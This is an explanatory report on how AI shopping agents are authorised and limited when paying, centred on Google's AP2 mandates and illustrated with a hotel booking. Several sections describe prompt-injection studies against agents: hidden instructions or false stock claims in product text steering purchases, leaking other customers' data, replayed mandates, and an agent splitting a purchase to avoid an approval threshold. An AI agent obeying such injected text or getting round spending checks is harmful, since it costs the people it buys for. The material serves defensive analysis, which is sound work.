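| Wallet | Traveller's signature on the Payment Mandate | Traveller's signature on the open Payment Mandate, agent's signature on the closed one, and the $600 limit |
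| Hotel | Traveller's signature on the Checkout Mandate, and its own checkout inside | Traveller's signature on the open Checkout Mandate, agent's signature on the closed one, its own checkout inside, and the limits on what the agent may buy |
| Payment processor | The Payment Mandate in the token, and the hash of the checkout | Both Payment Mandates in the token, and the hashes of the checkout and the open Checkout Mandate |

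In this mode, receipts also help prevent an agent from closing the same open mandate twice. An agent bargaining with two hotels might otherwise book both, so AP2 forbids it to try again until it has a receipt rejecting the first attempt.

The traveller's requirement that the booking be refundable is harder to enforce than the price. The hotel's signed checkout can include its refund terms, but version 0.2 has no standard constraint for them. The traveller could restrict the mandate to an item code that the hotel uses only for refundable rooms, as in the schematic. The traveller could also use a custom constraint, but a verifier must reject any constraint it does not recognise. If that happens, the hotel can ask the traveller to approve the final booking in person, which makes the transaction "Human Present".

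The hotel may also learn the $600 maximum. This figure appears only in the open Payment Mandate, which AP2 does not send to the hotel as merchant. But in AP2's example of this mode, the payment token carries the open mandate to the processor, and a hotel may process its own payments. Such a hotel would see the maximum only after signing a checkout at $510, but could keep it on record for the traveller's next booking.

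### Who vouches for the traveller's key

The hotel has never met the traveller and cannot tell from a public key who owns it. AP2's *Agent Authorization* describes two solutions, which require the hotel to trust different companies.

Under the User Credential model, an issuer such as the traveller's bank puts a digital credential in the traveller's wallet ahead of time. The hotel trusts the bank to ensure that the wallet signs mandates only with the traveller's consent. The same credential works with any number of agents, and the hotel does not need to know the companies behind them.

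Under the Trusted Agent Provider model, the company that supplies the agent signs the mandate instead of the traveller. It shows the mandate to the traveller in a part of its app that the language model does not control, gets the traveller's consent and signs with a key on its own servers. This is simpler to set up because the traveller needs no credential, but every hotel and wallet must decide which agent companies to trust. In this model, "the traveller's key" in the steps above is the company's key.

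Whether the traveller or the agent company signs could matter in court, because apparent authority has to rest on something the principal said or did. Signing with a bank-issued credential is plainly an act by the traveller. If the agent company signs instead, the hotel has the company's assurance that the traveller agreed, and would need the company's records to prove it if the traveller denied it.

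The hotel doesn't have to learn the traveller's name under either model. In AP2's example of a user credential, the merchant sees the last four digits of the card, the card network and an identification number for the credential, while the other details stay hidden. The mandates have no standard field for the user's name or age, so a mandate from a fifteen-year-old would look the same as one from an adult. The hotel can get a name from the booking form, but the signature shows only that the holder of a particular credential approved the purchase.

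### Why the agent counts as a potential attacker

AP2 does not trust the shopping agent at all, even when the agent comes from a reputable company and the traveller chose it. Security systems usually trust some software and try to keep attackers away from it.

The reason is prompt injection, in which someone places text where an agent will read it in order to change what the agent does. A hotel's room description could include a hidden instruction to ignore the traveller's budget. AP2's documentation assumes that preventing such attacks is infeasible with current agent security, so it lists every language model and agent, including the merchant's agent, as a potential attacker.

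For the same reason, AP2 requires every verification to run in deterministic code, meaning software that always gives the same answer for the same input. Suppose a manipulated agent presents a booking at $640. A language model acting as verifier might accept an explanation that the traveller had agreed to the extra $40. Code that only compares the price with the $600 limit rejects the payment whatever the explanation.

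The hotel, the wallet and the payment processor may all use language models to communicate, as long as code performs the checks. The trusted surface must not use one, because a manipulated model could show the traveller one booking and sign another.

The agent's private key needs similar protection. AP2 suggests making the language model request each signature from separate code, which inspects the closed mandate before signing it. That code can also keep the receipts out of the model's reach, so a manipulated model cannot falsely claim that a hotel rejected its first booking and then make a second one.

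These precautions limit the damage but don't make the agent choose well. An agent misled by a hidden instruction can still accept $595 for a room it could have had for $450, and every check will pass. The limits also depend on what the traveller signed, and the agent drafts that text. A manipulated agent could write a maximum of $900 into the open mandate on Monday. The trusted surface would display the figure accurately, but the traveller would have to notice it.

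### Delegation and negotiation

Version 0.2 has no rules for one shopping agent passing a mandate to another. AP2's specification describes delegation between agents as conceptually possible but outside its scope. Suppose the traveller's general assistant hands the hotel search to a specialist travel agent. The open mandates name the assistant's key, so a closed mandate signed by the specialist would fail verification. The specialist could find the room and leave the signing to the assistant, or the traveller could sign new mandates.

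AP2 also does not cover the bargaining. It works inside a separate commerce protocol, which handles catalogues, changes to the order and communication between the parties. The first record AP2 requires anyone to sign during a negotiation is the hotel's checkout, and by then the price is settled. AP2 keeps no record of any offers the agents exchanged before that.

This matters whenever the checkout and the conversation differ. If the hotel's agent promised free breakfast while negotiating a price of $510 and the checkout doesn't mention breakfast, the signatures are all valid but don't cover the promise. A traveller who approves the final booking has a chance to notice the omission. If the agent books alone, the code checks only the signed limits, which don't include breakfast.

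### Recognising a known agent

A hotel may want to know what software it is dealing with before it negotiates. Automated visitors to its website include price scrapers and fraudsters as well as agents acting for genuine customers, and most of them will never present a mandate. AP2 leaves identifying agents to the commerce protocol. Its designers wanted the limits to hold even for an untrustworthy agent.

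Visa designed its Trusted Agent Protocol for this purpose. *Protocol Deep Dive*, an unsigned comparison of payment protocols, dates the protocol's launch to 14 October 2025 and describes it as narrower than AP2, focused on authenticating agents between servers. An approved agent signs its requests to a merchant's website, and the merchant checks the signature against a public key in a directory. Mastercard's equivalent, Agent Pay, also requires agents to be registered and verified before they can make purchases.

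The hotel can use a recognised signature to verify that a request came from, say, an established company's shopping assistant, and so admit that agent while blocking unknown bots. But thousands of customers may use the same assistant, so the signature cannot prove that this traveller wanted this room at this price. The hotel needs a mandate or something similar to verify that.

The card companies are also working on authorisation, under names that are easy to confuse with those of their identification schemes. According to the FIDO Alliance, an industry association for open authentication standards, Mastercard has contributed a separate framework called Verifiable Intent to the alliance's work on purchases by agents. PYMNTS's *Visa Uses Payment Credentials to Verify AI Agents* (2026) reported that Visa released a new version of its agent wallet, Visa CLI, in November 2026.

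Identifying whom an agent acts for was still an open problem in autumn 2026. Andrew Shikiar, the FIDO Alliance's chief executive, wrote in the World Economic Forum's *Why trust in AI agents requires open global standards* (2026) that it remained unresolved who is on the other end when an agent starts a transaction, and how anyone could confirm it.

### Can the hotel's agent commit the hotel?

The traveller needs assurance too, because an agent that writes "we accept $510" on the hotel's behalf might be a fraud or might have no authority to accept that price.

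In AP2, the hotel signs the checkout to signal that it will fulfil the order. The Universal Commerce Protocol (UCP), a companion standard for the wider shopping process, specifies how to check that signature. Under UCP's *AP2 Mandates Extension*, a business publishes its public key at a fixed address on its website and signs the full terms of every checkout. The company running the traveller's agent must verify the signature before showing the checkout to the traveller. The Checkout Mandate includes the hotel's signature, so whoever signs the mandate approves the terms exactly as the hotel signed them.

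UCP also prevents either side from dropping these protections midway. If both support AP2, the hotel must sign its checkouts and refuse any order without a mandate. By default a checkout expires after six hours, so a traveller who is asleep when the agent asks for approval could lose the $510 price.

Because the hotel's own key signed the booking, the traveller has fairly strong evidence that the hotel agreed to the final terms, and doesn't have to ask what its agent was allowed to do. The arrangement is safest for the hotel if the agent cannot use that key. AP2's documentation gives the example of a merchant agent that talks to the shopping agent and then to the merchant's back-end systems. Ordinary code in those systems could sign a checkout only if the price meets the hotel's $420 floor. If the agent promised a room at $300, the traveller would not receive a signed checkout at that price.

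A hotel could also let its agent obtain signatures freely. A manipulated agent might then sell the room for $300 with a valid signature, and the traveller could not tell that the price was unauthorised. AP2 has no merchant's version of the open mandate, which would let a hotel manager sign limits on what the agent may sell. Publishing those limits would reveal the $420 floor, although the manager could sign a version that left out the price. Without either, a traveller who receives a promise before the checkout arrives has no signed evidence that the agent had the authority to make it.

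The signature also shows only that the signer controls the website where the key is published, not that the signer is the real hotel. A fraudster can register a similar web address, publish a key there and sign checkouts for rooms that don't exist. The traveller can reduce this risk by listing the real hotel's name and web address in the open mandate, but someone still has to find the right address first.

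### Versions and governance

AP2's *Core Concepts* describes the three mandates in the protocol's 2025 version. The Cart Mandate recorded a specific purchase that the user approved in person. The Intent Mandate let an agent buy in the user's absence and included, in ordinary language, the agent's interpretation of the user's request. The Payment Mandate showed the card network and the issuing bank that an AI agent was involved and whether the user was present.

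In version 0.2, the closed Checkout Mandate replaces the Cart Mandate, and the open mandates replace the Intent Mandate. The Payment Mandate is now an authorisation that the payment companies must verify. Version 0.2 also moved the limits into constraints that code can check, such as whether $510 is below $600. A verifier cannot reliably test whether a booking fits an agent's summary of what the traveller seemed to want.

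Google released version 0.2 of AP2 on the day it announced it was donating the protocol to the FIDO Alliance, saying the transfer of ownership would keep it "platform-agnostic and community-led". PYMNTS's *Google and Mastercard Contribute Agentic Commerce Standards to FIDO Alliance* dates the announcement to 28 April 2026 and reports that a working group will review and further develop AP2 and Verifiable Intent. The finished standard may therefore differ from version 0.2, which UCP's release of 25 August 2026 still referenced.

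Competing companies are writing the common rules together in two FIDO groups. One covers how users delegate actions to agents, and members from CVS Health, Google and OpenAI chaired it at its launch. The other covers payments, and members from Mastercard and Visa chair it, according to the FIDO Alliance.

According to UCP's documentation, version 0.2 of AP2 contradicts itself on how merchants should sign checkouts. The main text requires a signature method with a random element, while the security notes also allow other methods if the checkout contains enough random data. The documentation states that the unique identifier UCP gives every checkout already prevents anyone from guessing the contents. AP2's developers are considering adopting the more flexible rule.

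Other groups are writing standards for related parts of the same transaction. EMVCo, which manages the specifications for chip cards, has released a draft framework for card payments by agents for comment. PYMNTS's *EMVCo Framework Targets Consumer Intent in Agentic Payments* (2026) explains that the framework would let the parties to a card payment see information about what the consumer authorised. Meta, Sierra, Shopify, Stripe, Walmart and others are developing an open standard for how personal agents deal with businesses, according to PYMNTS's *Meta and Sierra Build Standard for How Personal Agents Interact With Businesses* (2026).

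PYMNTS's *The Alphabet Soup of Agentic Standards* (2026) tells merchants that no single standard will probably win out. A traveller's agent with valid mandates may therefore reach a hotel whose systems cannot read them. AP2 has an error code for that case, which the agent can take as a signal to fall back on an ordinary checkout.

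## How can an agent's spending be limited?

The traveller could tell the agent to spend no more than $600, or could set the digital wallet to refuse any payment above $600. An agent can exceed a limit that exists only in its instructions, as some buyer agents did in the experiment by Zhu and colleagues. The wallet's limit holds even if the agent makes a mistake or reads a hidden instruction in a hotel's room description, because the wallet controls the card and uses ordinary code to compare each payment with the limit.

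*Agent Contracts* (2026), a framework for capping the resources that agents use, calls these soft and hard enforcement. It deals mainly with the cost of running the models. Even with hard enforcement, a single expensive call to a model may exceed the budget before software can stop the agent. Payments are easier to control, because the signed checkout states the price before the wallet releases any money.

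A hard limit still depends on correct code. *Concordat* (2026), a software library for coordinating agents, lets one agent transfer part of its budget to another. An early version accepted negative amounts, so an agent could increase its own budget by transferring a negative sum. The same version did not enforce dollar budgets once they had run out. The next release fixed both errors.

### Eight kinds of limit

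The table applies each kind of limit to the traveller's bookings.

| Limit | Example | Who can check it | What the checker must see |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amount | At most $600 | Wallet, card network or bank | The price and currency |
| Payee | This hotel only | Wallet, card network or hotel | A reliable identity for the payee |
| Goods | Two nights at the refundable rate | Hotel | The itemised checkout |
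| Time window | Payment by midnight on Wednesday | Any of them | The date of the payment |
| Number of uses | One booking | Whoever records each use | Every earlier use |
| Recurrence | One booking a month | Whoever records each use | The dates of earlier uses |
| Cumulative budget | $1,500 for the year | Whoever sees every purchase | All earlier and pending amounts |
| Approval threshold | Ask the traveller above $450 | Whoever can hold the payment | The price and proof of approval |

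AP2's *Payment Mandate* and its counterpart for checkouts define standard constraints for all of these except the approval threshold. According to a draft submitted to the IETF, an internet standards body, Mastercard's Verifiable Intent has similar constraints on merchants, items, payees, amounts, budgets and recurrence.

Limits on amounts are the easiest to check, because every company that moves the money has to know how much to move. Limits on goods are harder to check. Under AP2, the wallet does not receive the checkout, so it cannot distinguish a refundable room from a non-refundable one. The hotel therefore has to enforce that limit, even though it might lose a sale by doing so. If the hotel ignores a failed check and takes the money, the traveller has to rely on the signed records afterwards.

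AP2 requires every item in the checkout to match an entry in the mandate, with no quantities missing or left over. If a hotel adds $40 of parking as a separate item, the checkout fails this check, but it passes if the hotel adds the $40 to the room rate instead and the total stays within $600.

Limits on the number of uses, recurrence and total spending require a record of past transactions. A wallet with data only on today's booking cannot detect another that the agent made yesterday through a different wallet.

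An approval threshold works only if the agent cannot approve its own purchases. In *Concordat*, a language model can request approval, but a separate function supplied by the application decides whether to grant it. AP2 users can get a similar effect by setting a low maximum. If the traveller signs a limit of $450, the agent can accept $430 on its own but must bring the $510 checkout back for the traveller's signature. The agent could try to avoid asking by splitting the stay into two one-night bookings at $255 each, so a threshold also needs a limit on the number of purchases or their total.

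### How a $600 cap can allow $3,000

Suppose the traveller has accounts with five payment providers that share no records. Each provider caps each purchase at $600 and accepts the traveller's mandate only once. A manipulated agent books five hotels for the same two nights, paying $600 for each through a different provider. Every provider sees one purchase within the cap and approves it. The traveller has spent $3,000 in total, and no provider has broken its rules.

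A cumulative cap of $600 would prevent this if one party saw all five purchases. The traveller could instead give each provider a separate allowance of $120 in advance. Total spending could then never exceed $600, even though the providers share no records, but no provider could pay for the $510 booking. Putting the whole $600 with one provider would allow that booking, but the agent could then pay only through that provider.

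A single provider can also fail to enforce the limit if its records lag behind its decisions. If five requests arrive together, the provider might check each one, find that the agent has spent nothing so far, and approve all five. The result is again $3,000. *AESP* (2026), a proposed payment protocol for agents, prevents this by checking the budget and reserving the amount for each request before processing the next. Its daily, weekly and monthly totals include these reservations. The traveller loses some flexibility, because while one hotel has $510 on hold, the agent has only $90 for any other.

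Lost connections cause a similar problem. If the wallet's reply never arrives, the agent's software cannot tell whether the payment went through, and trying again might pay twice. *Proof-Carrying Contracts* (2026) describes a ledger that records the payee and the maximum amount before it sends any request to a payment provider. A retry carries the same identifier as the original request, so the provider treats the two as one payment. If the software crashes after recording a payment but before requesting it, the ledger overstates what the agent has spent, which is safer than understating it.

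Limits can also combine in ways the user did not intend. Under *AESP*, a payment goes through if any of the user's policies permits it. A traveller who adds a $1,000 policy for emergencies without restricting its payees raises the hotel limit to $1,000 as well.

### Budgets, recurrence and expiry in AP2

AP2 handles repeated purchases by combining a budget with a recurrence constraint. Suppose the traveller plans three trips this year and signs these payment limits:

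```
amount range        up to $600 per payment
agent recurrence    on demand, at most 3 payments
budget              $1,500 in total
```

For each payment, the verifier adds the amount to what the agent has already spent under the mandate and rejects the payment if the sum exceeds $1,500. After bookings at $510 and $580, the agent has $410 left, so a third booking at $420 fails even though it is below $600. Without the budget, the mandate would allow $1,800.

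AP2 requires the wallet, and the card network where one takes part, to check these constraints. This requires a running total, but AP2 does not define a record shared between wallets. If five wallets each counted from zero, the agent could spend $7,500 on a $1,500 budget. The traveller can prevent this by adding another standard constraint, which restricts the mandate to named payment methods, and listing only one card held in a single wallet.

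AP2 forbids closing the same single-purchase mandate twice, but it relies on the code around the agent's signing key to prevent this. Payment companies may reject overlapping mandates but don't have to. *Zero-Trust Runtime Verification for Agentic Payment Protocols* (2026), which predates AP2 version 0.2, argues that a verifier should mark each mandate as consumed on first use and refuse it after that. *ActWithin* (2026), a study of mistaken payments in batches, accepts that protecting the signing process well enough would remove the danger of replay. The traveller has more reason to want the verifier's check, because it still works if someone compromises the agent's software.

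Ambiguities in version 0.2 could cause costly errors. The specification defines the maximum for a single payment in cents, but it gives no unit for the budget, and the example budget is 1000.00. If the agent's software wrote a $1,500 budget as 150000 cents and the wallet read the figure as dollars, the limit would be a hundred times too high. The recurrence rule allows a payment if the maximum is "greater than or equal to the current occurrences", but it doesn't say whether that count includes the payment under review. If the count excludes that payment, a limit of three payments allows four.

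The checkout side of AP2 is less developed. *ActWithin* points out that an agent cannot split the items in one open Checkout Mandate across several checkouts, so the traveller could not authorise three rooms in one mandate and have the agent book them one at a time. AP2 leaves this to future extensions, which would need a way to prevent duplicate orders.

An expiry date limits the damage when other limits are loose. A mandate for monthly payments of up to $600, with no budget and no maximum number of payments, allows $7,200 if it expires after twelve payments but only $1,800 if it expires after three. A short validity period also leaves less time for a thief to use a stolen agent key or for the traveller's plans to change, and verifiers have to remember a used mandate only until it expires. In Mastercard's Verifiable Intent, the final mandate that the agent signs lasts about five minutes.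 The open mandate has to last as long as the task, so AP2 advises agent companies to let users manage their active mandates and to notify them of what the agent does.

### Tokens for one merchant and one purchase

The Agentic Commerce Protocol, developed by OpenAI and the payments company Stripe, builds the limits into the payment token. Its *Delegate payment* documentation requires every token to specify a maximum amount, a currency, a merchant, a checkout session and an expiry time. The protocol currently supports only single-use tokens. A token for the hotel booking would let this hotel charge up to $510 once, for this checkout, so a thief who copied the token could not spend it anywhere else.

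A maximum on the payment token protects the traveller from the hotel better than from the agent. Stripe's *Process payment credentials from an agent* says that the agent sets the maximum to match the transaction total, so the hotel cannot charge $560 for a $510 booking. But if a manipulated agent agrees to pay $900, the maximum will be $900. Stripe uses "agent" for the whole application that collects the payment details, so either ordinary code or the language model could set the maximum, and the traveller's protection depends on which one does. The agent can revoke a token before the hotel uses it.

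Under the Agentic Commerce Protocol's *Delegated Payment Spec*, the merchant and its payment processor handle refunds and chargebacks for payments made with the tokens, as they do for any other card payment.

### Card tokens for a particular agent

Visa (2026) describes tokens that replace the card number and are tied to a specific agent and use. Visa checks each payment in real time against limits the user has set, which can include a spending cap, a restriction to certain categories of merchant, and a requirement for approval. A Stripe executive quoted in American Banker's *Stripe advances security for agentic commerce* says an agent can store a Visa or Mastercard token once and use it with any seller that accepts payments from agents.

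That reach helps with cumulative limits. Visa sees every payment made with its token, so it can add up bookings at five different hotels. But if the agent also holds a Mastercard token, neither network sees the other's payments. The categories are also broad, so a restriction to hotels would block a jeweller but not a $500 spa treatment charged by a hotel.

### Prefunded wallets

x402 is a payment standard backed by the cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase, and it takes its name from a code in the web's basic protocol. When an agent requests something that costs money, the server replies with status code 402, "Payment Required", and a price that software can read. The agent then pays in stablecoins, digital tokens designed to hold a constant value, usually one dollar. *Hardening x402* (2026) put the standard's volume in early 2026 at an estimated $600 million a year and described it as letting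 agents pay without human approval.

The simplest limit is the wallet's balance. If the traveller puts $600 into a wallet for the agent and nothing refills it, the agent cannot lose more than $600, whatever it does. An automatic top-up removes that protection. *Hardening x402* reports that earlier security work named spending limits in the application as a required control, because an agent might overpay or follow a malicious instruction.

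Prefunded wallets are weaker on refunds and privacy. A completed stablecoin transfer has no chargeback, so the traveller would need the hotel's cooperation or an extra service to recover the money. *Free-Riding the Agentic Web* (2026), a security analysis of x402, cites separate refund and escrow projects. Each x402 payment request also carries a web address, a description and a reason as readable text, which go first to the seller's server and then to the company that settles the payment. An agent that gave "anniversary trip" as its reason would disclose that to both.

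Agents can pay at the moment of request without using cryptocurrency. *APEX* (2026) adapts the pattern to a system modelled on UPI, India's instant bank transfer network, and checks a daily budget before each payment.

| | Agentic Commerce Protocol token | Visa agent token | Prefunded x402 wallet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Can the traveller get the money back? | Yes, through ordinary refunds and chargebacks | Yes, through ordinary refunds and chargebacks | Only if the seller agrees or an extra service holds the money |
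| Maximum loss | The token's maximum, once | The user's spending limit, or the card's own limit if there is none | The wallet's balance |
| Who learns about the purchase? | The agent's company, the merchant and its processor | The agent's company, the merchant, Visa and the bank | The merchant, the settlement company and anyone who can trace the transfer |

A payment method with a higher maximum loss can offer better protection if the money is likely to be recovered. Suppose a manipulated agent charges $5,000 to a traveller's card, and the traveller has a 90 percent chance of getting all of it back. The average loss is $500. If the agent instead empties a $600 wallet and the money can't be recovered, the traveller loses $600 every time.

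Privacy conflicts with cumulative limits in all three systems. Whoever enforces such a limit has to see every purchase that counts towards it, so a traveller who spreads payments around to avoid being profiled also makes the limit harder to enforce.

### What products allowed in late 2026

Visa and OpenAI announced an arrangement in June 2026 that would let users cap an AI agent's spending, restrict where it shops and decide when it needs approval, according to Axios' *Visa plugs OpenAI into payments infrastructure*. Visa would look for fraud and process refunds and chargebacks. The companies did not yet know what this would look like for users, and The Next Web's *OpenAI plugs Visa into ChatGPT so AI agents can shop and pay* found no launch date or price. OpenAI had retired an earlier attempt, Instant Checkout, in March after retailers objected to its 4 percent fee and few people used it.

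ChatGPT Wallet, which OpenAI launched on 13 November 2026 with American Express, Mastercard and Visa, relies on approval instead of preset limits. In *OpenAI wants ChatGPT Wallet to be ‘safe and easy to use’*, Constantin (2026) reports that after a one-time card setup, the user sees each proposed purchase, its total cost and the card that will be charged, then approves it with a fingerprint or face scan. OpenAI keeps a record of what the user allowed. The card network then issues a token with its own card number, security code and expiry date, so neither the agent nor the seller sees the real card details.

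For the hotel booking, the traveller would see the $510 total and decide whether to book, so a $600 cap would add little. A cap would matter more once users delegate purchases entirely. Constantin reports that OpenAI expects these users to set limits on spending, categories or time periods.

Sellers can refuse a payment that the user has approved. *ChatGPT Wallet lets agents pay without seeing your card number* (Pogorelec, 2026) explains that the tokens work with existing checkouts, but fraud filters may still reject them. OpenAI has asked websites to recognise signed requests from its agents, but United Airlines announced that week that it would block agents from booking tickets.

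### Should a person approve every purchase?

The best argument for approval is that a person can notice mistakes that no constraint covers. The traveller will probably spot the wrong weekend or a hotel in the wrong town, even if every signed limit allows the booking. Approval also stops a manipulated agent from paying on its own. Approving takes a few seconds, which is a minor inconvenience for a $510 booking that someone makes a few times a year.

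Wagman replies that an agent that must ask every time saves little work. Approval also becomes a weaker check with repetition, because a user who has confirmed a thousand correct purchases may not read the next one carefully. The Next Web quotes Jack Forestell, Visa's chief product and strategy officer, as saying that after a thousand approvals the agent asks, "Do you want me to just not check?" Some purchases are also too small or too fast for approval. Axios gives the example of coding agents that buy computing power or access to other software as they work, where a request for each payment would stop the job.

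These arguments concern different kinds of purchases, and a single product could apply a different rule to each. A cumulative budget suits frequent small payments, while an unusual or expensive purchase justifies interrupting the user. *AESP* can require review of the first payment under a new policy, when a misunderstanding is most likely to become apparent. Wagman suggests letting users specify when the agent must ask, such as "nothing nonrefundable without asking me." In the hotel booking, that rule would make the agent ask before accepting the $430 non-refundable rate, which a $450 price threshold would allow without asking.

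### Instructions that code cannot check

Anyone who adds a new constraint to AP2 must specify its name, its data fields and the procedure for evaluating it. The traveller could add "refundable only" this way, defining it, for example, as a full refund for any cancellation up to 24 hours before arrival. If the hotel's signed checkout states the refund percentage and the deadline in fixed fields, code can compare them with the traveller's terms. AP2 version 0.2 has no standard constraint for refunds, but companies could agree on one.

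No such procedure exists for "a hotel I would like". The traveller can replace it with measurable conditions, such as a guest rating of at least 8 out of 10 and a location within a kilometre of the station, but the agent can meet both and still book a noisy room above a nightclub. A noise condition would help only if hotels published reliable noise figures and the traveller thought to add the condition beforehand.

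AP2 does not let language models verify constraints, because a hidden instruction in the text they read could change their answer. To judge whether this traveller would like a particular hotel, a model would have to read the hotel's own description, which could contain such an instruction. The traveller could instead choose three acceptable hotels in advance and sign a mandate that names only those. Code can check that list easily, but the traveller would then have done much of the searching that the agent was supposed to do.

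## What can go wrong when every signature is valid?

The traveller's agent chooses a room by reading text that the hotel wrote. Suppose the hotel also has a smaller refundable room above the loading bay, priced at $590, and falsely states in its listing that this room has replaced the $510 one. The agent believes this and books the smaller room. The hotel signs a checkout for $590, the agent signs the two closed mandates, and the hashes match. Every check passes because the booking is with the right hotel, for two refundable nights, and below the $600 limit. If the smaller room is worth only $500 to the traveller, they end up $90 worse off than with no booking, when the $510 room would have left them $90 better off.

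The signatures show that nobody changed the booking after signing. They don't cover the listings, tool results and messages that led the agent to choose it. Researchers who attacked AP2 in 2026 exploited this gap in both versions of the protocol.

### Steering the agent's choice

In *Whispers of Wealth*, Debi, Zhu and Sen Gupta (2026) tested prompt injection on AP2 in January 2026. They built the mode in which the user approves the purchase, using four agents running on Gemini 2.5 Flash, and gave the same request for outdoor basketball shoes in every trial. In ten trials with ordinary product descriptions, the agent never ranked an irrelevant product first. When the researchers hid instructions in one product's description, the agent ranked that product first in all ten trials. The ranking plainly contradicted the user's preferences in six of them. In the other four, the product partly fitted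 the request, so it is less clear that the hidden instructions caused the ranking.

In a second attack, a dishonest user asked the agent directly for other customers' account data. The agent exposed such data in two of ten trials and made a partial attempt in three more. It sometimes accepted the user's claim to be someone else without checking again.

Ten trials per attack is a small sample, compatible with a true success rate of about 72 to 100 percent for the ranking attack and 6 to 51 percent for the data exposure. A high ranking also did not guarantee a purchase, because the user still had to approve the order. Debi and colleagues recommend filtering outside text before the model reads it and using separate code to control who may see account data, but they did not test either defence.

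### Using a valid mandate twice

A mandate can also cause harm without anyone misleading the agent. *Zero-Trust Runtime Verification for Agentic Payment Protocols*, by four eBay researchers, describes two such flaws in version 0.1. In a replay, someone submits a valid mandate a second time. In a context-binding failure, a mandate meant for one merchant or task works for another. Agents make both more likely because their software retries when a reply is slow, runs tasks in parallel and may copy mandates into logs that other people can read.

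One proposed verifier adds two checks. Each mandate carries a number that the verifier accepts only once, and a hash of the task, the agent, the merchant and the permitted action. The verifier recomputes the hash from the incoming request and rejects any mismatch. In simulations, this verifier stopped every attack, while one that checked only signatures and expiry dates stopped none. Both checks were necessary, because a mandate with only the single-use number could still be redirected to another merchant, and one with only the hash could be reused at the same merchant.

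Verification took about 3.8 milliseconds at 10,000 transactions per second, and the list of used numbers peaked at about 12 megabytes of memory. The perfect score is unsurprising, since the simulated attacks were exactly the ones that the two checks rule out. The researchers acknowledge that their verifier cannot help if someone manipulates an agent into obtaining a valid mandate for the wrong purchase. The verifier would accept the $590 room, because the mandate is new and names the right hotel.

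### Forty-eight threats in version 0.2

Version 0.2 added defences against replay. *Beyond the Mandate* (Aviv, Gandh and colleagues, 2026) analysed that version in August 2026. The paper followed a transaction from key creation to receipt storage and considered five ways to deploy the protocol. In the simplest, one agent acts for each side. The others add separate tool servers, teams of agents, a marketplace that represents many sellers, or a tool server that buyer and seller share. The paper identified 48 threats and grouped them by what the attack corrupts.

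| What the attack corrupts | Threats | Example in the hotel booking |
|---|---|---|
| The information behind a mandate | 10 | A false listing leads the agent to the $590 room |
| Signing authority | 9 | A thief copies the hotel's signing key |
| Software and directories that the parties rely on | 13 | The agent connects to an impostor's server |
| The state of the transaction | 9 | The agent submits one mandate twice |
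| Records of responsibility | 7 | A marketplace's signature hides which hotel sold the room |

To calculate each threat's risk score, the researchers average two scores out of ten, one for the severity of the software flaw and one for features such as the agent's autonomy and unpredictability. They multiply the average by 0.97 because they demonstrated the attacks only in tests. Misleading an agent before it signs scored 8.3 for severity and 6.5 for the agent's features, so its risk score is 0.97 × (8.3 + 6.5) ÷ 2 = 7.2, just above the high-risk threshold of 7.0. Eight threats reached that threshold in at least one type of deployment. Reusing a mandate is a medium risk, with a risk score of 6.3 for one agent and 6.7 for several.

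Eight outside experts applied the same method to samples of the threats and arrived at the original risk level in 111 of 120 ratings. This suggests that the scoring is consistent, but says nothing about how often the attacks would succeed in commerce. No complete public deployment of AP2 existed, so Aviv and colleagues built their own testbed and demonstrated all eight high-risk threats there, in five scenarios:

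- A user wanted a camera for at most $50 but authorised up to $80, payable to anyone. The seller's terms had made the higher limit look like a routine allowance, and the agent's own consent check had become too lenient after an update.
- An agent connected to a lookalike service that supported only version 0.1, and so lost the newer protections.
- A fraudster's agent supplied false risk data with a stolen card. The wallet and the payment processor accepted the data unsigned and skipped an extra identity check.
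- A shared tool server allowed a competitor to use functions reserved for another company.
- A wallet provider serving many merchants gave one merchant a payment token belonging to a rival's customer.

The proposed remedies mostly rely on ordinary code. The approval screen should show the exact maximum and warn the user if the mandate doesn't restrict the payee. Agents should refuse to fall back to an older version, and verifiers should reject risk data unless an authorised source has signed it. Shared systems should check which company is making each request and which company owns each record.

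Several of the scenarios depend on careless deployment choices, such as accepting a service address that only resembles the correct one. They therefore show what AP2 permits, and a careful company could avoid many of them without waiting for a new version.

### Do the limits contain the damage?

AP2 is designed on the assumption that nobody can prevent prompt injection, so it relies on constraints to limit the loss. Its *Security and Privacy Considerations* argues that enforcing constraints keeps the worst-case impact "strictly bounded", as reported in *Signing the Transaction but Not the Decision* (Louck, Dvir and Stulman, 2026).

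The traveller's $600 limit prevents a $5,000 loss but still allows smaller ones. A limit of $520 would have blocked the $590 room, but also a good room at $550. Any limit loose enough to let the agent bargain also lets a dishonest seller overcharge.

The bound also depends on someone setting the constraints. Version 0.2 comes with two sample shopping agents. The one for purchases that a user approves leaves the list of constraints empty, and AP2's software treats an empty list as satisfied. In that mode the user's review is supposed to catch mistakes, but a traveller who sees a $590 room on the approval screen cannot tell that the $510 room is still available.

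The other sample agent, which buys in the user's absence, sets a maximum amount and a list of permitted payees. Louck and colleagues applied both constraints to manipulated purchases by 27 models. The payee list rejected all 634 payments redirected to an attacker, and a maximum set at the requested price rejected all 534 inflated charges. But the maximum let through all 597 unrequested extras because the total matched the displayed price. A tight maximum also rejected all 567 purchases of a more expensive product, but a generous one did not.

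### A false fact is harder to resist than an instruction

Louck and colleagues also ran three kinds of attack on the unmodified sample code for purchases that a user approves. In each one, a merchant's product text misled the shopping agent. The first made the agent look up another customer's payment methods in 90 percent of 50 trials. The second produced a signed cart that differed from the listing, for example in price, in 56 percent of 50 trials. Both sets of trials used Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, the sample's default model. The researchers had reworded these attacks over three rounds, starting from success rates of 32 and 14 percent, so the final rates apply to a persistent attacker.

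The third attack resembles the false hotel listing. The product text made a false claim about stock or about which product had replaced another, but gave no instructions. The agent then recommended the more expensive product in 73 percent of 90 trials on Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, the successor to the default model. Training a model to ignore instructions in product text therefore doesn't help. An agent also can't usefully disregard every notice that a room has been withdrawn, because some of those notices are true.

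More capable models were not reliably safer. The false claim succeeded in 23 to 73 percent of trials across seventeen Google models, and Gemini 3.1 Pro was near the top at 67 percent. GPT-5.5 followed the claim in 41 percent of trials and Claude Opus 5 in only 1 percent. Claude often checked availability with the merchant or suggested a third product, so a model can learn to verify such claims. Checking would help the traveller less if the hotel's booking system showed the same false information.

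How the text reached the agent also mattered. Google's consumer assistant rejected the false claim in all eight trials when the researchers pasted it into the chat, but followed the claim in all twelve trials when it fetched a web page containing it. The assistant never chose the more expensive product when it fetched an otherwise identical page without the claim. Shopping agents fetch most of their information, so filtering what users type gives little protection.

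### Checking the decision as well as the transaction

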